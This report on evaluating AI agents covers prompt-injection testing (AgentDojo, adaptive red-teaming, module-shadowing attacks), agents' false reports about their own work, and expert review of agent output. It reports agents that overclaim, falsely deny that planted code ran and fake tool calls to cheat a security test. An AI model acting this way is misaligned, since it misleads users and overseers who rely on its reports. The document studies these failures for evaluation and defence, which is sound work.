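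The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that older tools were already good at finding flaws, although such thoroughly searched code may have had few left. The startup AISLE also claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

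Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's gain over older models in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear. Running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget would settle the question. The clearer practical benefit is that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. This is partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, which saves work for the people who would otherwise have to check each report.

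### When the agent is the target

An agent that reads emails, web pages and shared files will sometimes read text written by an attacker. If the agent follows instructions in that text, the attacker has taken over some of the agent's powers. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Asking an agent whether it would follow hostile instructions reveals very little, because almost any current model will say that it wouldn't. Its prompt may contain a rule against following them, but the rule helps only if the agent recognises the text as hostile, and a competent attacker will try to make it look like an ordinary part of the job. An agent that recognises the attack may still fail, because models sometimes refuse a request in words but carry it out through a tool call.

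Testers therefore plant the hostile text and check the end state to see whether the attacker got what they wanted. They also have to check whether the user did. Suppose a test of three agents gave these results:

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops working when it suspects an attack | 90% | 20% | 3% |
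| Ignores the attack and finishes the task | 90% | 85% | 3% |

If only successful attacks count, the agent that does nothing is the safest of the three and the other two are equally good. But anyone who wants to disrupt a company could stop the second agent by sending it suspicious emails. AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, made it standard to report all three figures. It gives agents jobs in simulated email, banking and travel services and plants hostile instructions in the data that their tools return.

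A fixed list of attacks tends to make an agent look safer than it is, because developers can train the agent to resist those attacks, while a real attacker can study the defence and try something else. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, used AgentDojo to test an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for that agent, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both tests, so the lower rate was mainly due to the age of the attacks.

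Attackers can also keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 of those attempts, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may need fewer attempts because they learn from each failure.

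In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for producing prompts that get past the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. The method targeted safeguards against misuse, not agents reading hostile emails, but it shows that programs, as well as people, can adapt their attacks.

Results from adaptive attackers are hard to compare. An agent that withstands a week of attacks by two beginners may be less secure than one that an expert team breaks on the third day. A result therefore means little without the number of attempts, the time allowed and what the attackers knew about the defence. Fixed lists of attacks remain useful for simpler checks, such as whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

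### Running a file after recognising the danger

Some attacks contain no instructions for an agent to ignore. In module shadowing, an attacker plants a file with the same name as a trusted component. Programs load standard components by name, so the computer loads the planted file. The planted code runs, then the trusted component works as usual and the agent's task continues normally.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, tested how 15 models dealt with module shadowing. Each agent received a one-sentence request to process data in a folder that also contained a planted file. The planted code did nothing but write a marker file when it ran. In the direct version, the planted file replaced a component that agents usually load themselves. In the indirect version, it replaced one that other components load for the agent. Each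 model did both versions three times, for a total of 90 trials.

The planted code ran in 23 of the 45 direct trials and 39 of the 45 indirect ones. The researchers compared what happened in these 62 trials with what the agents wrote.

| What the agent wrote | Trials, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Some awareness of a risk, at any point in the run | 46 |
| An explanation of how the planted file could replace the trusted one | 28 |
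| A mention of the issue in the final report | 13 |
| A mention of the issue, with a false denial that the code had run | 3 |

The figure of 46 includes agents that may not have known the code was dangerous when it ran, because the researchers counted any comment on the file's side effect as awareness, even one made afterwards. A stricter count includes only the 29 trials in which the agent explained the danger and the code ran in the same step, ran later, or never ran. The code still ran in 10 of those trials (34%), but this was far less often than in the other 61, where it ran in 52 (85%).

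In one of the 10 failures, an agent running Qwen3.8-Max wrote that it should not run the file, then used an ordinary component that loaded it indirectly. Gemini 3.8 Flash first isolated its programs from the folder, then loaded the planted file to test its theory about what the file did. A tester who credited the stated intention or the correct diagnosis would have passed both agents.

GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern. It never mentioned a risk before or during any of its six trials, yet the planted code never ran because the agent always started its programs from a different folder. It may have recognised the danger without writing it down, or it may have used that folder out of habit. Models also differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal, so failing to mention a risk is weak evidence that a model missed it.

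### Why the researchers needed separate file logs

None of the records the agents left was enough to establish what had happened. The final reports were the least reliable. One agent, running GLM-5.3, reported that the planted file had never run, although it had run 19 times.

Checking the folder at the end of the run could also give the wrong result. Agents had deleted the marker file in 6 of the 62 trials and overwritten it in 4, so such a check could have mistaken some of these runs for safe ones. In another trial, the planted code never ran, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been. The commands in the transcript were more useful, but in most of the indirect trials the agent never named the component that the planted file replaced, so someone reading only the commands could easily miss the moment when the code ran.

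Yang and colleagues therefore ran a monitor outside the agent's environment, where the agent could not change it. It recorded every time a file appeared, changed, moved or disappeared. The researchers matched these records to the times of the agent's commands and counted the code as having run only when both sources agreed. The outcome checks described earlier compare the end state with a goal, which works when the goal is a lasting change, such as a refund. A security breach may last less than a second and leave nothing behind, so the tester also needs a history of the system.

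The missing warnings are harder to judge than the false denials. The request was only for data processing, so an agent might have thought a security warning was outside its job, especially if it had seen that the code was harmless. A user would still want to know that an unknown program had run on their computer. Repeating the test with an instruction to report anything suspicious would show how many of the omissions came from the wording of the request.

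The researchers counted an attack as successful if the code ran, whether or not the agent finished its task. Two of the 28 trials in which the code didn't run ended without a final answer. In one, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the danger and didn't run the code, but it then used up all its steps inspecting its surroundings and gave the user no answer.

The study used one harness with no internet access and only six trials per model, so its percentages are a rough guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The planted code never ran in the 25 trials with full protection, but this is almost true by definition, because full protection meant that the agent's programs could not load the file. A harness could provide the same protection by starting every program outside the shared folder, whether or not the agent recognised the danger.

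## Checking what agents say about their own work

The agent that denied running a planted file, which had run 19 times, made that false claim in its final report. Agents can also predict before they start whether they will succeed, and report their progress as they work. A tester can check a prediction against the outcome, a progress report against the state of the environment at that moment, and a final report against the end state or the transcript.

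### Predictions before the work starts

If an agent could accurately predict which tasks it will complete, a developer could give it those tasks and send the others to a stronger model or a person. Accurate predictions need both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail.

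Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Suppose an agent predicted a 90% and a 60% chance of success on two tasks it completed, and 80% and 50% on two it failed. The success has the higher score in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks and predicts 30% for every one is well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

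*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can predict whether a code repair will work, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of the model wrote each repair, and other copies estimated its chance of success. One of these saw only the task and the existing code, another saw the finished repair, and a third saw the same repair but was told to look for bugs before estimating.

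| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the repair | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and seeing the repair didn't help them tell successful repairs from failed ones. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the lack of improvement is surprising, because the repair should have been the most useful evidence. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. In one case, the copy of the model that hadn't seen the repair gave it a 45% chance of working because the exact name of a browser setting was uncertain. The copy that saw the tidy finished code gave it 82%,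 but the repair failed.

Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. The models predicted less success on the harder tasks, but their predictions dropped less than their actual success rates did.

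Overconfidence can lead to bad decisions even when an agent acts sensibly on what it believes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) let models choose whether to attempt tasks when failure was costly. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too high. In the bandit experiment, by contrast, the model usually calculated correctly but chose wrongly.

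### Progress reports during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also had copies of each model read the unfinished transcript at three points and estimate the chance of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimates fell by nearly the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the decline was little use for deciding which runs to stop. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models instead became more overconfident as they worked.

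Many harnesses rely on a simpler report, the model's signal that it has finished. In one telecom task, the agent had to raise a customer's connection speed to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5 and declared the task done, and the harness stopped the run. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested such reports in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* by requiring τ²-bench agents to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags meant that the agent still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. A program determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point and reading the state of the environment.

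Four of the 11 models tested on the full set of telecom tasks almost never included the tag naming their current stage of the task. Among the other seven, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct tag in more than 90% of messages before acting and nearly 90% after finishing, but in only 6% to 12% of those in between. Most wrong tags in the middle of a task named a stage the agent had already passed. In the five models that made the most mid-task errors, only 10% to 18% of those wrong tags claimed completion too early.

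The newest models had a different weakness. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time after completing it, when it tended to report that work remained. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. Some of these errors may come from ambiguity in what the tag means. If an agent correctly passes a customer to a human, its task is complete, but the customer's problem isn't solved. GPT-6 Astra's score also depends on how the program reads its messages. Under the strict version of the program, it scored zero at every stage because it put its tags inside a data format that this version rejects.

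Wang and colleagues then built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks that let them choose when a report was due. Models again did worst in the middle of a task, but mostly because they left out the report or made another tool call instead. Telling a model which stage it had reached generally didn't close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't have been the main problem. A reminder at the end of the prompt helped by at most 9.3 percentage points, while six of the seven original models had gaps of 29 to 89 points between their unfinished and finished stages.

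What agents reported could also change when the amount of finished work stayed the same. When the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The increase is weak evidence of dishonesty, because an agent might reasonably consider its own part finished, but better evidence that a harness shouldn't treat "completed" as proof that the whole task is done.

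### Final claims checked against the end state

Advani looked for false successes in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark's end-state check had already marked 1,730 of the runs as failures. A program searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases that claim completion, such as "all set", and phrases that admit failure or hand the customer to a person. It classified 616 runs as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear.

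Phrase search worked better here than in poker, where it was a poor way to read decisions. People who checked 200 of the messages agreed with the search's results 91.5% of the time. The search still can't identify which change was missing. If an agent truthfully reports a cancellation but also refunded the wrong amount, the run may count as a false success even though the closing message never mentioned the refund.

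False successes made up between 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the data, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the phone. Advani hypothesizes that a second party who can see the result discourages or corrects false claims. But the telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways, and the 3% is only 15 cases.

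The rates also varied among models, from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before answering, and its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the requested action should have worked, not checks of whether it had.

AppWorld agents' records of whether they succeeded allow a similar test that doesn't depend on wording. In 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result, the agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%). This figure excludes 3,120 runs with no recorded result and two of the four agent designs, which always recorded success when they stopped. The agents ran on GPT-4o and three other models from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

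### Final claims checked against the transcript

Some false claims can't be detected by checking the end state of a task. For example, reviewing files doesn't change them, so a database check can't show whether an agent opened them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead compared agents' final reports with their transcripts. They define an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's transcript shows it did not do.

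The OverclaimBench test has five review tasks, such as checking mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. Each of 12 models attempted every task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. Each task's files all fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so a complete review was possible.

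A program counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files. The agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They admitted the gap in 152 of these, failed to mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a full review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the last two groups misleading. Together they number 622, or 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

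The count is lenient because an agent passes if it sees even one line of every file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. The researchers designed the tasks to require long, careful reviews because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce overclaims. The rates therefore describe demanding reviews rather than everyday requests.

The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether leaving some unread mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The unread files are the likely cause, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Some of the difference may come from combining five tasks with defects of different difficulty. Agents that admitted their gaps missed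 even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the rest still needed checking.

In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that each do part of the reading. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% (depending on the model) of the reviews that were still incomplete had misleading reports.

### Reports in real coding sessions

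Benchmarks can show that agents make false claims, but not how often developers receive them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions that developers had chosen to share. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another checked the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported.

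The researchers found at least one such claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. The claims ranged from small miscounts to false statements about whether software was running, so the figure doesn't mean 37% of the work was bad. The true share of reports with such claims could also be higher, because the researchers didn't count claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the surviving records.

Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of false claim agents make using a separate set of 339 that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were false. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had examined an older version. In both cases, the work and the passing checks were real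 but didn't support the claim. Dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 further user messages on average, and a median of about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, and kept 16,118 episodes. Two experts judged about 93% of a sample to be genuine. Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes, less often than they broke instructions or misread the developer's intentions.

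This method misses any false claim that the developer didn't notice or corrected without comment. It probably misses many, because the developer has to discover that a report is false before objecting to it. The study also isn't independent of Yang and colleagues' work, which used some of the same sessions and took its challenged claims from Tang and colleagues' labels.

The share of episodes involving inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes per user message fell, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more common. The increase in share was not statistically significant among agents in code editors or among agents in command-line programs when each group was analyzed separately. Command-line sessions had more inaccurate reports and made up more of the later data, which may explain part of the increase.

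### How often a report is false

These percentages have different denominators, which can make the same number of false reports look common or rare.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of the narrower group | Share of the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, τ²-bench | 616 false successes | 36% of 1,730 failed runs | 6% of 9,876 runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | 622 misleading reports | 80% of 774 incomplete runs | 55% of 1,140 runs |
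| Tang and colleagues | About 3,640 episodes of inaccurate reporting | 23% of 16,118 episodes | 18 for every 100 sessions |

The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports shows how an agent behaves after falling short. The share of all runs that end in a misleading report also depends on how often the agent falls short, so the choice of measure can change which model looks worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports were misleading in 95% of its incomplete reviews, and Claude Sonnet 5's in 83%. But Sonnet completed fewer reviews, so 62% of all its runs ended in a misleading report, compared with 56% of Sol's.

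A user who receives a confident report also needs to know how likely it is to be false. If every successful τ²-bench run ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 such claims were false, or 7%. In OverclaimBench, 988 runs either touched every file or ended with a misleading report. If none of the reports from complete runs mentioned a gap, 63% of the reports that mentioned no gap were misleading. A confident report is therefore much stronger evidence that the work was done after a routine customer-service task than after a long review.

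Yang and colleagues' results can be counted by report or by individual claim. The accuracy figures they published for their detector imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims they could settle, or one in five, were unfaithful. A report usually contains several claims, so the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim was higher, at more than one in three.

### False claims and intent to deceive

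None of these counts shows that an agent meant to mislead. A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and the tests compare statements with records, not with what the agent believes. Smyth and colleagues chose their definition partly because it requires no judgement about intent.

Many false reports could be honest mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had not written the repairs in the same run, yet they too believed that failed repairs would work. An agent that reports a failed repair as a success may be just as mistaken. An agent may also pass on a subagent's false claim without checking it.

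When an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, the claim is harder to explain as misplaced confidence, because the agent's context includes a record of what it opened. The claim still might not be a lie, since a model trained with rewards for reports that sound complete can learn to write them without intending to deceive the reader. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. They cite OpenAI, which said its earlier model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts for looking successful.

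Tampering with the record of its work is more direct evidence of an agent's intent. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked systems at the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. A transcript is therefore good evidence only if the harness writes it and the agent can't change it.

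OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the term "blocker deception" for cases in which a model doesn't tell the user about an obstacle that stopped its work. The omission misleads the user whether or not the model intended it to. To establish intent, researchers would have to show that the model had detected the obstacle and that it mentioned obstacles less often when it had something to gain from silence.

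### Why LLM judges miss false successes

Companies often use LLM judges to check agents' work because a judge can read any transcript and needs no custom program. Advani tested whether five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) could tell false successes from real ones in a sample of τ²-bench runs, and tried five ways of prompting them. Sonnet 4.5 had the best AUROC, at 0.64. No judge scored above 0.65 even when given the full task specification.

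Sonnet 4.5 got its best result when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which suggests that the message hurt more than it helped. The judges consistently rated runs with confident endings as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. They were right about the admitted failures, since all of those runs in this sample had failed. But judges often miss a failure when the agent confidently reports success, so a developer who trains agents on their verdicts may reward false reports.

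Most of these judges are old, and newer ones can do much better when given a more specific task. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and checks the records for evidence of each one. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

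Those figures measure agreement with the researchers' own labels and come from public coding projects, so they don't show that the detector would have solved Advani's problem. The improvement could come from the newer model, the checking of individual claims or the clearer records. Running GPT-6 Astra on Advani's transcripts with both sets of instructions would separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of checking individual claims.

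Even a judge that notices something wrong may not find the mistake. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave models 536 synthetic transcripts, most of them unsafe. The errors included telling a user that an email had been sent when the email tool had reported a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, but only 36 when it also had to identify the faulty steps and the exact type of each error. A reviewer who is told only whether a run is safe still has to read the whole transcript to find any errors.

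### Cheap detectors and direct checks

Advani also trained simple programs to recognise false successes from patterns of words or tool calls. On tasks left out of the training data, the AUROC was about 0.83 for τ²-bench and 0.95 for AppWorld. The programs take about a millisecond per run, so a company could check every conversation.

At this level of accuracy, a detector can choose which runs a person should read but can't replace the person. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims of success and 70 are false, about the same proportion as in τ²-bench. If the τ²-bench detector flags the 100 most suspicious runs, Advani's results imply that about 50 will be false successes and the other 50 false alarms. The detector would miss the remaining 20 or so false successes.

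Advani reports that when the detector and the best judge each flagged one run in ten, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the judge caught 13%. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs but nearly half of the judge's, which makes the comparison unfair to the judge. Even a perfect judge that flagged one run in ten could have caught only about 21% of the false successes in its test runs. The gap in AUROC, 0.83 for the detector against 0.64 for the judge, is more meaningful because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

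A detector that learns from wording also becomes less accurate when the wording changes. When Advani trained a detector on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area recovered most of the loss. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in 20% to 25% of cases. An agent trained to satisfy such a detector could learn to phrase its false claims differently.

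Checking the state directly avoids this problem, because the agent's description doesn't affect whether a refund was issued. But someone has to write the check and apply it to the right thing, as the health check on the older website shows. For file reviews, the check can be very simple. OverclaimBench's program finds unread files from the tool results alone, so a harness could list them in every report without relying on the agent to disclose them.

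### Asking and training agents to disclose gaps

An easier remedy is to tell the agent to report what it didn't do. OverclaimBench's prompts already asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, so a general request isn't enough. More specific instructions may work better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Developers who use the models in another harness would have to write and test similar instructions themselves.

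An instruction can also make an agent more cautious without making it better at telling bad work from good. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points for bad repairs and 11 for good ones. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average, but they were no better at identifying the bad repairs. Claude lowered its estimates by 16 points for bad repairs and 8 for good ones. The larger drop for bad repairs would be an improvement, but it could be due to chance. The bug search raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

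Developers can instead train a model on whether its statements turn out to be true. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies this to predictions an agent makes during a task. Its form of reinforcement learning already has the agent attempt each task several times, so training can compare each attempt's success or failure with the agent's stated confidence. The researchers report that this turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early sign of whether it would succeed.

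Training for honest final reports has a less encouraging record. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still wrote misleading reports for 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with long, tedious ones, or its effect may not have lasted into the newer models.

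Tests of these remedies must also account for models that can detect when they are being evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting this. If a model reports more honestly in tests than in real use, a remedy can look successful without changing the reports users receive. Sampling reports from real sessions, as Yang and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

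An agent that says nothing definite would also get full marks on a test that counts only false claims. Yang and colleagues propose writing three reports about the same work: one overstated, one accurate, and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting.

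## Real projects, expert reviewers and field trials

An outcome check works when its author can say in advance what every good result has in common. But two good company logos may share nothing that a program could test, and a bad logo may have the right size and file format. Testers then need a qualified person to judge the work, ideally by the standards of the people who would use it or pay for it.

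In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried using detailed checklists to judge freelance projects. They found that work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in fields like design, so they switched to asking reviewers whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Software also needs human judgement, though it seems to need less than design does. Tests can show whether code works, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also have to read the code and build on it for years. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

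METR paid four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave their main reason.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore used 68% as the human baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would accept its code on 24%, the raw difference is 36 points. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives 35%, which reduces the difference to 25 points.

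The real averages were close to this example. The acceptance rate was 35 points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24 points below it after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The human baseline has only 47 changes, so by a standard calculation the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted difference in the example would be between 16 and 30 points, which is still a clear gap.

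The maintainers' objections also went beyond trivial details. They rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and put about 85% of the human changes at 80% or higher. When METR counted every test-passing change above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still about half of their scores from the tests alone. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests.

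The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer whose change needs work usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. An agent might fix many of these problems after one comment, or avoid them with better instructions. The study shows how much work a maintainer would still have to do after receiving a first draft.

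METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would mean the tests were becoming more misleading. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (August 2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use.

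All four changes that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing a change that had passed would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

Four changes are too few to show that the acceptance rate was zero. Even if reviewers would accept 40% of such changes, they would reject four in a row 13% of the time. The August study was also more demanding. It counted missing tests as a fault, while maintainers in the later study were told to ignore them. The original human changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

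### Freelance work that a client would pay for

The Remote Labor Index applies the same idea to many more kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, including animations, building designs, games and data analyses, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project has the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product a professional delivered. The professionals took 11.5 hours on a typical project, and the median price was $200.

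An agent receives a project's brief and files and submits its own version. A reviewer opens the agent's version and the professional's and compares both with the brief. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The researchers also had reviewers compare pairs of AI submissions and say which came closer to completing the project. These comparisons showed that newer agents were improving even though nearly all of them were failing.

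新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports a July 2026 update by the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI. The November results come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
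| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In October 2025, the best agent failed on 97.5% of the projects, which was good evidence that agents could talk about freelance work but not do it. That is now wrong as a general claim, because Fable 5.2 matched or beat a paid professional on about two projects in five, and it had to deliver files that a person could open and inspect.

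The agent still failed on the other three in five projects. A client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed has to check every one, because agents' confident reports are not a reliable guide. The success rate also gives a $50 project the same weight as a $10,000 one. If an agent succeeds mostly on low-paying projects, its share of the total payment would be smaller than its success rate.

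Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July round, the harness included a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The agents in METR's study had no such reviewer. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. These differences make it hard to compare models, but they don't weaken the conclusion that agents can do some of this work, because a client would hire the whole system.

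Mazeika and colleagues' index excludes projects that required talking to a client, physical labour or a long wait for results. It also excludes work that reviewers couldn't easily inspect in a browser, such as the server side of a website. Agents may do worse on the first group and better on the second, so 41.3% doesn't estimate the share of all freelance work they could do. 新智元 adds that the usual link between human working time and difficulty, on which time horizons depend, did not hold for the index's projects.

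### How far to trust the reviewers

Mazeika and colleagues report that their reviewers agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This sounds reassuring, but at that time almost every submission was a failure. Two reviewers who each accepted 3% of submissions at random would also agree 94% of the time, since

$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.94$$

The agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether reviewers agree on close cases, which have become more common as agents have improved. Two reviewers who each accepted 41% of submissions at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94% agreement on current agents' work would be much stronger evidence of consistent judgment.

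The index also lacks a human baseline like METR's. It compares each submission with one professional's version, but a second competent freelancer might not always match that version either. Suppose reviewers accepted second freelancers' work 68% of the time, as METR's maintainers did with human code. Fable 5.2's 41.3% would then be about 61% of the human rate. Commissioning a second human version of a few dozen projects would make it possible to estimate the actual human rate.

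LLM judges would be cheaper than human reviewers, but their scores have been too high. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety adjusted automatic judges to match human verdicts on older models, then tried them on newer ones. The judges ranked the newer models roughly correctly but overestimated Opus 4.8's success rate by a factor of about 2.5 (about 21% of projects instead of 8.3%) and GPT-5.5's by a factor of nearly three.

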